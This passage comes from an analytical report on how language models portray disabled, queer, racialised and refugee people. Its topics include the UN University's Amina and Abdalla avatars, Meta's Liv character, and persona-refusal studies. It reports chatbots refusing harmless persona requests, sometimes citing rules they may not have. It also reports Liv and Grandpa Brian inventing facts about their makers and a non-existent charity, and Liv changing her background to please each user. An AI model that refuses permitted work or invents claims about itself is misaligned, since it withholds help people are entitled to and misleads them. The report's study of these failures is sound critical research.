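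None of these studies measured how often people bring up their identity in ordinary speech, and there seems to be no such figure for doctor's appointments or chats about the holidays. The closest evidence comes from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' participants, but they were answering a survey in writing. No group's 15 most characteristic words included a racial term, though the researchers don't report how many participants mentioned race. The disability posts on Reddit don't help either, because Bombieri and colleagues selected people who had mentioned a disability.

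We have no measurement of how often gender or sexuality comes up in a queer patient's real appointments, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose one in ten appointments is about transition or sexual health, and gender or sexuality comes up in one in twenty of the rest. Gender or sexuality would then come up in about 15 per cent of appointments (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145). For the rate to reach Llama 3.1 70B's 84 per cent, about 83 per cent of appointments would have to be about transition or sexual health. The model's rate would still look too high even if these assumptions were badly wrong, especially as the queer patients included gay men and lesbians who have no transition to discuss.

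A count of mentions also fails to separate passing references to identity from conversations about it. A gay man who says that he and his husband are going skiing has mentioned his sexuality, but the conversation is still about skiing. A developer who removed every such mention would make gay characters less realistic, because straight characters often talk about their wives and husbands. Researchers should record separately whether identity comes up and whether it becomes the subject. They could then compare both figures with those from recordings of real conversations, if the speakers consented.

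### Similarities and differences with disability

The most obvious similarity among these portrayals is the emphasis on resilience. The word "resilience" distinguishes Black personas from white ones in the AAAI audit, "brave" and "resilient" are among the keywords for minority groups in Ostrow and Lopez's survey, and the disabled personas' posts are full of references to strength and determination. As in inspiration porn, the praise comes with little explanation of what caused the hardship. Identity also takes the place of everyday topics, with the disabled personas writing less about hiking and dinner and the queer ones saying less about skiing.

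Queer and disabled characters face different hardships, however. Queer characters often have trouble with other people, such as an aunt who misgenders them or parents who don't accept them. Disabled characters more often struggle with noise, fatigue or their own feelings, and then learn acceptance. This treatment of disabled characters is closer to the medical model of disability, while that of queer characters is closer to the social model. Racialised characters get ancestors, music and food, for which the disabled personas have no real equivalent.

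The queer characters also seem less cheerful than the disabled ones. Llama's transgender character, for instance, is anxious and exhausted. Differences in the models and prompts could explain some of this.

Developers shouldn't aim for the same amount of identity talk from every group. A blind man with a broken arm may need discharge instructions in a format he can read, and may have to learn to use his cane with the other hand. His blindness is more relevant to the appointment than a gay patient's sexuality usually is. If a developer told a model to mention identity less often for every character, the gay patient could become more believable but the blind patient less believable.

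## Two public characters: the UN University's Amina and Meta's Liv

Most of the characters described so far spoke only to researchers and their participants. Amina, a simulated Sudanese refugee, and Liv, a simulated Black queer mother, were online, where the public could question them. Critics objected to what both characters said and to the decision to create them.

### The documents behind Amina

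*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes Amina as a middle-aged woman in Metche, an overcrowded camp in eastern Chad whose residents are mostly Masalit people from Darfur. A second character, Abdalla, commands a unit of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that many of these refugees fled. The Centre for Policy Research at the United Nations University, a think tank within the UN, put both characters online as talking video avatars. OpenAI's language models generate what they say, using retrieval-augmented generation to draw on a separate collection of documents for each character.

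Persona-L's developers gathered their stories by hand, whereas Albrecht used "anthropologist agents", software from Novapersonas that finds and organises documents by itself. For each character, the agent collected several dozen surveys, reports and articles, and a similar number of cultural items, including literature, folklore, religious texts, local news, social media posts and discussions among emigrants. Albrecht says the pilot is far from the ideal, in which an agent would search the existing research, collect what a community has written and made, assess all of it by ethical standards and keep it up to date.

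Much of this material comes from people unlike Amina. Aid agencies and think tanks wrote many of the reports. Few people in the region have internet access, particularly in Darfur, where combatants have destroyed telephone networks, so the online posts come largely from nearby towns and from abroad. Albrecht argues that they still give useful insight into the culture. That is probably true, but women in Metche without phones have contributed very little to the character meant to represent them.

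Albrecht suggests several uses. During an epidemic or heavy fighting, an agency could ask Amina survey questions instead of sending interviewers. Staff could also use Amina's answers to quickly make a case to donors about whom to help first. Mediators could practise with Abdalla, and Amina and Abdalla could talk to each other in a rehearsal for a community dialogue.

### Sixteen correct answers out of twenty

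To test Amina, Albrecht took 20 questions from four sources outside the document collection. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among real refugees. Amina got 16 right, or 80 per cent. The paper doesn't report the score expected from guessing, but readers can estimate it from the printed questions.

| Type of question | Number | Amina's correct answers | Expected from guessing |
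|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Three options | 4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Four options | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Open | 2 | 2 | about 0 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | about 8 |

Amina clearly did better than guessing overall, but not on the yes-or-no questions. Tossing a coin would get at least 8 of the 12 right about one time in five, and answering "yes" every time would have got 10 right.

The other eight questions were often easy or generously marked. One was about who makes up most of the refugees in Chad, and it came just after Amina had answered nearly the same question about the camp. When asked which of four dangers she had met on the journey, Amina named three, which counted as correct because they included the most common one. Another was whether education, nutrition or medical care was the biggest challenge for children. The expected answer, education, was based on a finding that 83 per cent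 of children had no access to school, which doesn't show that refugees consider this worse than hunger.

Two of the four mistakes concerned schooling. Amina said she had been to school, but 77 per cent of the women surveyed had not. She also said her children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, but 54 per cent of households said theirs had not. An agency that relied on Amina might hand out written instructions that many women in the camp couldn't read.

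The survey data also have problems. Seven questions came from two surveys carried out in 2021, before the war that Amina fled in her backstory. Three of her four mistakes were on these questions, so her answers might have been right for the people who arrived later. She answered 12 of the 13 questions from newer sources correctly, but none of those four sources was a survey of Metche, and one covered people who had just reached two border crossings.

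Albrecht hypothesised that documents chosen by an anthropologist agent would make the answers realistic. Testing this would require asking the same model the same questions without the documents, which Albrecht did not do. News reports in the model's training data may already have contained many of the answers. Amina said that "nearly 90 per cent" of the refugees were women and children, a statistic few people would quote when describing their neighbours. Albrecht acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can check what its models learned in training, and calls the test preliminary.

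Even 20 correct answers would show only that Amina gives the majority's answer. She said she had borrowed money, as 58 per cent of refugees in one survey had, but an agency planning a loan scheme would also need to know about the other 42 per cent.

### A very reasonable commander

Abdalla had no comparable test. In a practice negotiation, a mediator asks Abdalla to let food convoys through to El Fasher. Abdalla insists on military escorts, but in the next message agrees that monitoring by community representatives, without soldiers, "sounds like a pragmatic approach". Albrecht considers this change of position typical of negotiations with armed groups and says it revealed possible openings for aid.

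Abdalla talks about transparency and needs-based assessment, much like an aid official. The paper doesn't compare his answers with a record of real talks with the RSF, whose actions Human Rights Watch and others have called crimes against humanity. A mediator who practised with him could expect far too much goodwill at the real meeting.

Albrecht then had the two characters discuss what would make life better in the region. Amina asked for food, clean water, healthcare and schools, and Abdalla agreed. Amina called it "encouraging" to hear this from someone in his position, though she later asked him to acknowledge the effect of his actions on innocent people. Albrecht calls their points of agreement surprising and a possible basis for real solutions. The characters probably agreed because chatbots tend to be agreeable, whatever role they are given.

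### Refugees who can speak for themselves

Albrecht presented both characters to aid workers, mediators and development experts at a workshop in May 2025 and reports their criticisms in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025). One participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones can tell their own stories. Others said that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life" and worried that the characters might play down real suffering. The conversation between Amina and Abdalla somewhat supports that worry.

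Albrecht replies that the project is an experiment meant to start a discussion before companies develop the technology without humanitarian organisations, and that it does not propose these characters as ready solutions. This is a fair defence of building a prototype, and the working paper prints all 20 of Amina's answers, so others can find the faults in them. But the paper goes further, claiming that personas can replace older methods in some high-risk situations. It also suggests surveying replicas of people who are about to be displaced to predict where they will go.

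The paper strongly recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review Amina and have real authority to approve or change her. UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, took a similar position on AI in general in 2026, calling for "meaningful participation of the communities we serve". Yet Albrecht reports no such review of Amina. The acknowledgements name students, an art director and an adviser who used to work for Doctors Without Borders, but no refugee organisation. The experimental stage is a good time to try such a review, because the reviewers can still stop the project easily.

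### When interviewers can't go

The best argument for Amina is that some places are too dangerous for interviewers. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, face-to-face surveys could have put staff and residents at risk. Albrecht argues that where a survey is impossible, answers from a persona may be better than no data. Even a rough idea of what people need could help an agency send the right supplies in its first delivery.

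However, an agency that can't survey people can still read the documents that Amina draws on. Its staff can see when each was written and where they disagree, whereas Amina gives one confident answer without a date or a sample size. Her answers can include last week's events only if somebody has already reported them, and the agency could read that report itself. The persona may still save time when there are hundreds of documents and staff have little time to read them, but so would a search tool that quotes its sources.

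Albrecht also hopes that personas will avoid a bias in ordinary surveys, in which people tell aid workers whatever seems likely to bring help. But Amina's collection includes reports based on such surveys, so her answers may have the same bias.

Knowing when to trust a persona in an inaccessible place is also hard, because there are no current answers to compare it with. A developer could record the persona's predictions while a place is closed off and check them once interviewers can return. If the predictions were right in several such places, the argument would be much stronger. Aid agencies have surveyed refugees in the camps in Chad, so the camps are not a good example of an inaccessible place. The argument fits Abdalla better, because interviewing active fighters is dangerous and ethically difficult, though a mediator can also practise with someone who has negotiated with the RSF.

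Two other projects depend less on whether a model can portray refugees accurately. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) had a model write interview answers as refugees whose needs the researchers had specified in advance. Because the researchers already know those needs, they can use the transcripts to test whether software identifies them correctly. The test doesn't require the transcripts to show what real refugees want. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026), the user imagines being a refugee who is leaving home, while the instructions forbid the chatbot to play one. This avoids presenting a chatbot's words as a refugee's testimony but, like a blindfold exercise, it asks people to imagine a life they haven't lived.

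### Liv, "truth-teller"

Meta launched 28 AI characters in September 2023. Its announcement, *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023), names only those played by celebrities, such as Snoop Dogg's Dungeon Master, and says users' conversations will help improve the company's models. Liv was one of the others. Her Instagram profile read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller", and she had 1,390 followers, according to Know Your Meme's *Meta AI-Generated Users*. Other characters included Grandpa Brian, supposedly a retired Black businessman from Harlem, a dog lover called Becca and an alien called Alvin.

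Few people took notice. Meta dropped the celebrity characters in July 2024. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* reports that the remaining accounts had already stopped posting in April, but users could still chat with them. On 27 December 2024, the Financial Times published an interview in which a Meta executive, Connor Hayes, predicted that AI characters would one day have accounts much as people do. Users then looked for such characters, found the old ones and assumed they were new.

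On 3 January 2025, the columnist Karen Attiah questioned Liv and posted the replies. By the end of the conversation, Liv's profile had disappeared. Attiah's Washington Post article, *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (2025), includes the replies that caused the most outrage, in which Liv described her creators.

### What Liv said about her makers

Liv told Attiah that a team of twelve had created her: ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man, led by a Dr Rachel Kim. She also said that her existence "currently perpetuates harm". Journalists often reported this as a confession. Ma (2025), in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, wrote that a Meta account had admitted its engineers didn't match its claimed race and gender. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

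| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Meta created and managed Liv | Meta confirmed it |
| Liv gave different users different family backgrounds | Users posted the conversations |
| Twelve people made Liv, none of them Black | Only Liv's own statement |
| Dr Rachel Kim led the team | Only Liv's own statement |
| Liv had tools for guessing a user's background | Only Liv's own statement |

Meta has not addressed whether Liv's claims were true, according to NBC News' *Meta shuts down AI character accounts on Facebook, Instagram after outcry* (2025), and it is unclear whether Dr Kim exists. Attiah notes that Meta's AI advisory group consisted entirely of white men, but we can't infer from this who designed Liv.

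A language model's information about its makers comes only from its training text and the instructions it receives. Neither is likely to list the race of everyone who worked on one character. If a user asks for the figures, the model can still produce a plausible answer, and a mostly white, male team is plausible for a technology company. Attiah had also just asked why Liv's creators hadn't based her on Black queer characters, which made an answer about a lack of diversity more likely. Each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, so an invented admission makes further ones more likely.

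Meta's chatbot Grandpa Brian told a CNN reporter that his character was based on interviews at a New York charity called Seniors Share Wisdom. Nover reports in *Meta wants AI users* that no such organisation exists. Brian also said that Meta put emotional manipulation ahead of the truth in pursuit of profit. Neither answer is evidence of how Meta developed the character or why, though Meta may well have wanted profit.

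Liv's shifting background is evidence of unreliability, whatever the cause. She told Attiah, who is Black, that she was half African American. She told a white journalist that she had grown up in an Italian American home, and told others that she was Ethiopian and Italian. Liv said she guessed users' backgrounds from their language and adjusted her own to match. That may be true, but a model without a fixed life story would also invent a new one in each conversation. Researchers could have distinguished the two explanations by sending the same questions many times from different accounts, changing only the style of the messages.

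Attiah said in both the column and NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025) that she did not accept Liv's statements as fact. But she also wrote in the column that Liv "said the quiet part out loud" about being designed for white audiences, which treats the chatbot's account of its design as more reliable than it is.

### Digital blackface

"Digital blackface" is the online counterpart of the minstrel shows of nineteenth-century America, in which white performers darkened their faces and caricatured Black people for entertainment. The Washington Post column uses the term for white and other non-Black people adopting Black speech, mannerisms, images and stereotypes, and says that Black academics have been warning about it for more than a decade. The people who do this are usually influencers who put on a Black accent to seem cool, but Futurism also applies the term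 to companies that pretend to be Black for their own gain.

Liv greeted Attiah with "spill the tea", slang for sharing gossip. When Attiah asked how she celebrated her African American heritage, Liv mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and her mother's fried chicken and collard greens, although she had already said that her mother was white. Asked about the white side of the family, she listed corned beef, pierogies and babka. The model evidently reduced both sides to holidays and food, much as the racialised personas in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' study talked about salsa and kimchi. Unlike a remark about pierogies, however, a caricature of Black speech has a history behind it.

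The charge doesn't depend on Liv's claims about her makers, because anyone can read the stereotyped replies and no one disputes that Meta owned the account. Attiah also objects that technology companies use such characters to keep people engaged while Black creators are underpaid. If Black writers had designed Liv, that would have answered part of this objection, and they might have removed the reference to fried chicken, but a company would still have been presenting software as a Black woman.

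One could reply that novelists and screenwriters also invent people of other races, and that a cast with no Black characters, which is nearly what language models produce when nobody specifies race, would be worse. Attiah answers the comparison with fiction by saying that characters in a film or novel have a consistent story that an audience can come to know, whereas Liv became whatever the model predicted would keep a user talking. That describes Liv well, but a company could fix it by giving the next character a detailed biography. Attiah expressed a more basic preference when NPR asked whether such characters should be diverse, answering, "I would prefer humans."

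Attiah also raised a risk to users. Meta and others have discussed chatbots as friends and sources of support, so someone struggling with being Black or queer might become attached to a character who then says that she shouldn't exist. There is no report of this happening with Liv.

### A bug and a backlash

Meta said that it removed the accounts because a bug stopped people from blocking them. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* reports that users had complained of this, so the bug was probably real. But it does not fully explain the deletion, because the accounts had existed for more than a year, Meta removed them on the day the criticism peaked, and a company can usually fix a block button without deleting accounts. Most likely, the bug mattered because so many people suddenly wanted to block Liv, and Meta saw no reason to save a failed experiment.

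The number of deleted accounts is uncertain. Axios reports that 27 other profiles were deleted along with Liv's, but NBC News describes around a dozen that remained from 2023.

Characters made by users stayed online. Meta had opened its character-building tool to the public in 2024, and some of the most popular characters made with it on Instagram were "girlfriends". Meta also said it would continue to promote AI-generated content. It is unclear whether Meta has since launched another character of its own with a marginalised identity.

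### Labels, participation and benefit

Both characters had labels, but the labels could still confuse people. Liv's profile said "AI managed by Meta", and CNN's *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (2025) reports that even the pictures of her supposed children had small watermarks. PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* (2025) notes that the same profile called her a truth-teller and carried a blue tick. Amina's website, quoted in *Chat with an AI Generated Refugee*, introduced "a woman living in the overcrowded Metche refugee camp" and called the chatbot her "digital replica". The working paper calls Amina hypothetical, so there was no woman to replicate. A visitor who understood that the avatar was artificial could still have believed that it repeated a real person's views.

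Amina was supposed to inform decisions about refugees, so a mistake could send food or medicine to the wrong people. Meta wanted Liv to be entertaining, and her mistakes mainly affected how users saw Black and queer people. Amina's accuracy therefore needed much stronger evidence, and Albrecht at least published a test and its limitations. Meta has published neither Liv's instructions nor any account of how it developed her.

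Neither organisation has shown that the people portrayed had a say. There is no sign that Darfuri refugees approved Amina, and nobody outside Meta knows whether Black queer women worked on Liv. The benefits went to the organisations. The UN University got a research project and a public debate, and Meta got conversations it could use to improve its models, though probably not many. Refugees could eventually benefit if a tool like Amina helped agencies respond faster, but Albrecht's pilot did not test whether it would. Liv offered to support the queer Black community with "helpful resources" once Meta had rebuilt her with Black creators, but the chatbot had no power to keep that promise.

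## When models refuse to take on an identity

Meta deleted its AI character Liv after a public outcry. Other characters never reach the public because the model apologises and refuses when prompted to play them. Researchers call this a false refusal if the request was harmless.

### Three kinds of refusal

A model can decline the persona, as in "I cannot be a gay person, as I am an artificial intelligence", an example from *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024). It can also accept the persona but decline the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) describes replies that don't object to the persona but call it inappropriate to judge whether a text is offensive. Or the model can answer in character that someone like the persona couldn't do the task. A bare "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with this request" doesn't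 show whether the model refused because of the persona or the task.

The best-known example of an in-character refusal comes from *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which tested older models, including Llama 2, on reasoning problems. Scores fell when the models took on some demographic personas, including a physically disabled person. One model replied with an apology that "as a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform mathematical calculations". Physical disability doesn't stop anyone doing arithmetic, so this refusal is itself a stereotype. The prompt may have encouraged it, because one of the researchers' templates told the model to mirror "the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which, taken literally, requires assumptions about what a disabled person can't do.

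Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'*, reused those templates with 36 personas and asked four models to judge whether a character's behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. Refusals were rare. In a set of about 2,600 stories, no model refused more than 11 times for any persona, and GPT-4o-mini never refused. But GPT-4o-mini judged only 50.7 per cent of the stories correctly as a physically disabled person, compared with 56.3 per cent as an able-bodied person and 58.0 per cent without a persona. Knowing a country's customs doesn't depend on physical ability, so a model that never refuses can still reflect the assumption that disabled people know less. However, Mistral, the least accurate of the four, did better with the disabled persona.

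### Sixteen models and fifteen personas

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran the most systematic count of false refusals. They tested 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The 15 personas covered five genders, three races (Black, White and Asian), five religious descriptions, and physically disabled and able-bodied people. The three tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate how polite a text is, and rate how offensive a text is.

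The researchers also wrote nine versions of each prompt, because small changes in wording can change a model's reply. With fifteen personas, that made 135 combinations for every text, which was too many to run, so they drew ten at random for each text. Every model still received about 127,000 prompts.

Software counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "it is not appropriate". Nobody checked the results by hand, and the researchers accept that they may have missed some refusals. The method could also overcount them, because the list of phrases includes "no,". Some prompts ask whether a certain kind of person "would" classify a pair of sentences in a certain way, so the answer "No, they would call it neutral" would count as a refusal. These prompts also require the model to predict how a whole group would answer rather than play a person, and a model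 can reasonably decline to do that because members of the group disagree with each other.

When given personas, the models refused on average 1.4 per cent of the logic prompts, 5.6 per cent of the politeness prompts and 14.7 per cent of the offensiveness prompts. Refusals of the offensiveness prompts varied widely between models. Two Llama 2 models from 2023 refused 77 and 87 per cent, while half of the 16 models refused about 2 per cent or less.

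Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues don't state the average without personas, but they give the difference for the five models with substantial increases. Subtracting it gives the right-hand column.

| Refusals on the offensiveness task | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% | 0.0% |
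| Gemma 2 27B | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Assuming personas made no difference to the other 11 models, the average refusal rate without them was about 11 per cent. Most of that comes from the two Llama 2 models, which refused to judge offensive texts with or without a persona. Excluding those two, the average is about 5.1 per cent with personas and 1.6 per cent without. The researchers suggest that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. That seems right for models like Llama 2, but in Qwen1.5 32B and the larger Gemma 2 models the persona accounts for nearly every refusal.

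The answer format strongly affected how often some models refused. A third of the prompts were open, letting the model answer at any length, and the rest told it to give only a label. Qwen1.5 32B refused 52 per cent of the open prompts but only 17.3 per cent of all prompts, so it must have refused almost none of the label-only ones. The same calculation gives a similar result for Gemma 2 9B. The instruction to "only answer with the label" apparently stopped nearly all refusals by both models. The Llama 2 models, by contrast, refused open prompts less often than label-only ones.

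### Which personas models refuse

Averaged over models and tasks, the Black persona had the highest refusal rate and the able-bodied persona the lowest.

| Highest rates | | Lowest rates | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black person | 14.7% | Christian person | 5.6% |
| White person | 12.3% | Woman | 4.5% |
| Transgender woman | 8.4% | Atheist | 4.5% |
| Muslim person | 8.3% | Man | 4.3% |
| Transgender man | 8.3% | Able-bodied person | 4.2% |

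The physically disabled persona is in neither list, so its rate must be between 5.6 and 8.3 per cent, higher than the able-bodied persona's but well below the White persona's.

These averages also hide large differences between models. Some never refused the Black persona, while others refused it 40 per cent of the time. Qwen1.5 32B most often refused non-binary and transgender personas, at rates of 15 to 16 per cent. Researchers who tested only one of these models could have concluded that refusals are mostly about race, mostly about gender or not a problem, depending on which one they chose.

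The word used for a group can affect refusals as much as the choice of group. Luz de Araujo and Roth gave seven models 162 personas with the instruction "You are a…", followed by questions on general knowledge, social bias, personal attitudes and offensive tweets. Gemma 7B refused 28.7 per cent of the time as a "black person" and 3.0 per cent as an "african-american person". On the attitude questions, GPT-4 was five times as likely to refuse as a "black person" than as an "african-american person", and three times as likely to refuse as a "homosexual person" than as a "gay person". The researchers note that Black and African American are not exact synonyms, but a sensible rule would treat the two personas the same way.

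The models' stated reasons were no more consistent. GPT-4 declined to answer as the far-right politician Jörg Haider 98 per cent of the time on the grounds that he was a real person, but declined to answer as Rosa Luxemburg, also a real person, only 23 per cent of the time. Across the seven models, the average refusal rate was 10.5 per cent for a person with a fascist ideology, 9.0 per cent for a Black person and 4.3 per cent for a White person. Luz de Araujo and Roth think developers may well want models to refuse fascist personas, but it is hard to believe that any developer wanted them to refuse the Black persona almost as often.

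### A refusal that cites a policy

The clearest refusal on grounds of disability comes from HER-32B, one of the role-play models that Xiao and colleagues tested in 2026. It refused to introduce itself as some of their personas with an intellectual disability, citing policies against "dehumanizing or stereotypical depictions of vulnerable groups".

Xiao and colleagues don't report how often this happened or show that such a policy exists. A model's account of its own rules isn't evidence of what those rules are, just as Liv's account of her creators wasn't evidence about Meta's staff. The developers' published rules are a more reliable source. HER-32B may have learned in training to mention policy in this situation without anyone having decided that it shouldn't role-play people with intellectual disabilities.

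HER-32B also refused to play an accountant whose profile it judged contradictory, partly because someone so neurotic and disagreeable might not have a stable career in accounting. Xiao and colleagues call this a form of stereotyping, since such accountants exist. Their criticism is right about the personality traits, but the model's response also cited the accountant's lack of education, which is a fair objection to the profile.

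### Newer models and White users

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) report refusal rates for more recent models in *Framing the Narrative*. They preceded political survey questions with a short biography of the user, such as "I am a Black man in my 40s" followed by the person's education and political views. The model was not asked to adopt this identity, so the results show whether a user's stated identity affects refusals, which is a similar but not identical question to whether models refuse personas. None of the 2,700 biographies mentioned a disability.

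Most of the open models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B, refused less than 1 per cent of the prompts. The exceptions were the two Llama models, one of which dates from 2024. All three commercial models refused more than 1 per cent.

| | Refused at first attempt | Race or ethnicity refused most |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | Indigenous (43%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | White (22.0%) |
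| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | White (11.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | differences below 5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | differences below 5 points |

Claude Haiku 5.5's refusals varied with the topic and the user's politics, and race was not the main influence on them. The model refused 72 per cent of the questions about abortion but only 2.5 per cent of those about the war in Ukraine. It refused 25.5 per cent of the time for users described as conservative, 16.2 per cent for liberal users and 11.9 per cent for politically neutral ones.

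Older results only partly support the common worry that refusals fall mainly on marginalised groups. In Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' averages, models refused the Black persona more often than the White one, the Muslim more often than the Christian, and transgender people more often than men and women. But the White persona had the second-highest refusal rate overall, above every religious, transgender and disabled persona. In the researchers' regression, which holds the model, task and wording constant, the odds of a refusal were about ten times as high for a White persona as for an able-bodied one, and 1.6 times as high for a Black persona as for a White one. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 4 Scout now refuse the White persona more often than the Black one.

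Models may refuse some personas because safety training teaches them to associate the names of certain groups with harmful requests. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B to write harmful text about 41 groups. The models generally refused more often when the target was Jewish, Muslim, Mexican or transgender than when it was American, Taoist or male. They should have refused to write the abuse about any group. But a model that has learned to link "Muslim" with abusive requests might also refuse a harmless request to play a Muslim persona.

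That can't be the whole explanation, because White people are not a typical target of such requests. Any mention of race may be enough to trigger a refusal. The models in Kamruzzaman and colleagues' study often refused Black, White and dark-skinned personas on the grounds that the request relied on "harmful stereotypes about race". Nobody has tested either explanation by changing a model's safety training and recounting the refusals.

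### What missing answers do to an average

Uneven refusals can distort a study even if every answer the model gives is accurate. Suppose a researcher has a model rate 100 messages from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very offensive), once as a Black person and once as an Asian person. With no refusals, the Black persona's ratings average 4.0 and the Asian persona's average 2.0, for an overall average of 3.0. Now suppose the model refuses to rate 40 of the messages as the Black person and none as the Asian person.

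| | Black persona | Asian persona | All answers | Both personas weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 40 refusals at random | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.75 | 3.0 |
| 40 refusals on the worst messages | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

If the refusals are random, the Black persona's average stays the same, but that persona now supplies only 60 of the 160 answers, so the overall average drops to 2.75. The researcher can correct this by giving both personas equal weight.

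However, refusals are unlikely to be random, since models refuse more often when the content is sensitive. In the last row, the 40 missing ratings would all have been 5s. The Black persona now seems to find the messages less offensive, the gap between the personas shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.3, and equal weights no longer restore the right answer. The researcher can't detect the error from the remaining answers. Each missing rating could be anything from 1 to 5, so the researcher can be certain only that the Black persona's true average lies between 2.4 and 4.0. In general, if a share r of the answers is missing on a five-point scale, the range of possible averages is 4r wide.

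In a study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59 per cent of the prompts with a biography. In most of the other cases, it discussed the issue without choosing an option, so a search for "I'm sorry" would miss these replies. Ratings were missing for 47 per cent of conservative users and 37 per cent of liberal ones. In the available ratings, the model's answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 1.06 points, but the difference fell to 0.90 when the researchers compared only the cases in which it had answered both. They left Gemini out of this part of the analysis.

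For Claude Haiku 5.5, the same check reduced the difference only from 0.62 to 0.58. But the difference could have disappeared if all the model's missing answers had been as unfavourable as possible.

The researchers resubmitted failed prompts up to five times, and Claude Haiku 5.5 eventually answered more than a quarter of those it had first refused. These answers showed a smaller difference between liberals and conservatives, 0.47 points, so they may not be typical of the rest. Anyone who publishes simulated answers should therefore report how many are missing for each persona and how many came only after repeated attempts.

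### Protection, erasure or chance?

Refusal could protect a group from a bad portrayal, such as Persona-L's characters with Down syndrome, whom the caregivers who tried the system found relentlessly cheerful and too articulate. But HER-32B refused only some of the time, so a user who kept asking would still get portrayals. Each persona also had 25 attributes besides the disability, which gave the model plenty of other material to use. It is also insulting to treat any self-introduction by a person with an intellectual disability as dehumanising.

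The opposite complaint is that refusal erases people. A transport planner who fills a simulated town with a model like HER-32B may end up with fewer residents with intellectual disabilities than intended and never notice. The town would be even less varied than persona collapse already makes it. This is a loss only if the missing answers would have been worth having, and there is little evidence that a model's answers for people with intellectual disabilities would be. A refusal would do some good if it led the planner to interview real passengers, but switching to a model that doesn't refuse is much easier.

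Both arguments depend on the refusals being intentional, but the measurements provide little evidence of that. A policy would produce similar responses to similar requests, yet these models changed their response when a user wrote "African-American" instead of "Black", asked for a one-word label or tried again. Refusal rates also rose in some new versions and fell in others, with no obvious principle behind the changes. On the offensiveness task, the rate fell from 87 per cent for Llama 2 13B to 0.1 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, but rose from 0.2 per cent for Gemma 7B to 13 per cent for Gemma 2 9B.

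Refusals this erratic do little to protect the group being portrayed. Someone who wants a racist caricature can reword the prompt until the model complies. A researcher comparing personas has to use the same wording for all of them, and so is more likely to end up with missing responses for some personas.

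## Whether a model should accept or decline: written rules, arguments and sample requests

The refusals that researchers have counted follow no obvious policy, so they are weak evidence of what developers intend. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. Their rules on hatred and deception settle a few persona requests, such as a request to pose as a disabled person through a secret account, but leave many others undecided.

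### Written rules

OpenAI announced the latest version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's five underlying values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

These values are too general to settle whether a model should play a blind shopper. The chain of command is more useful because it ranks instructions by who gives them. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system instructions, developers' instructions and users' instructions. Guidelines come last, and the context of a request can override them. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave the example that a user's request for a realistic pirate is enough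 to lift the guideline against swearing. By the same reasoning, a model should agree to answer as a deaf teenager unless a higher rule forbids it. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reproduces a list of rules from the February 2025 version of the spec, including one that could forbid some portrayals, "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups." A cruel imitation of somebody's speech would break this rule, but portraying a blind woman as always proud and grateful would not, because that stereotype is flattering, not hateful. Many of the faults that researchers have found in simulated disabled people are flattering stereotypes.

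The October 2026 version also lets users and developers explicitly ask for a particular perspective. The model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. So if a user mentions being blind and then asks about immigration, the model should not answer as it imagines a blind person would.

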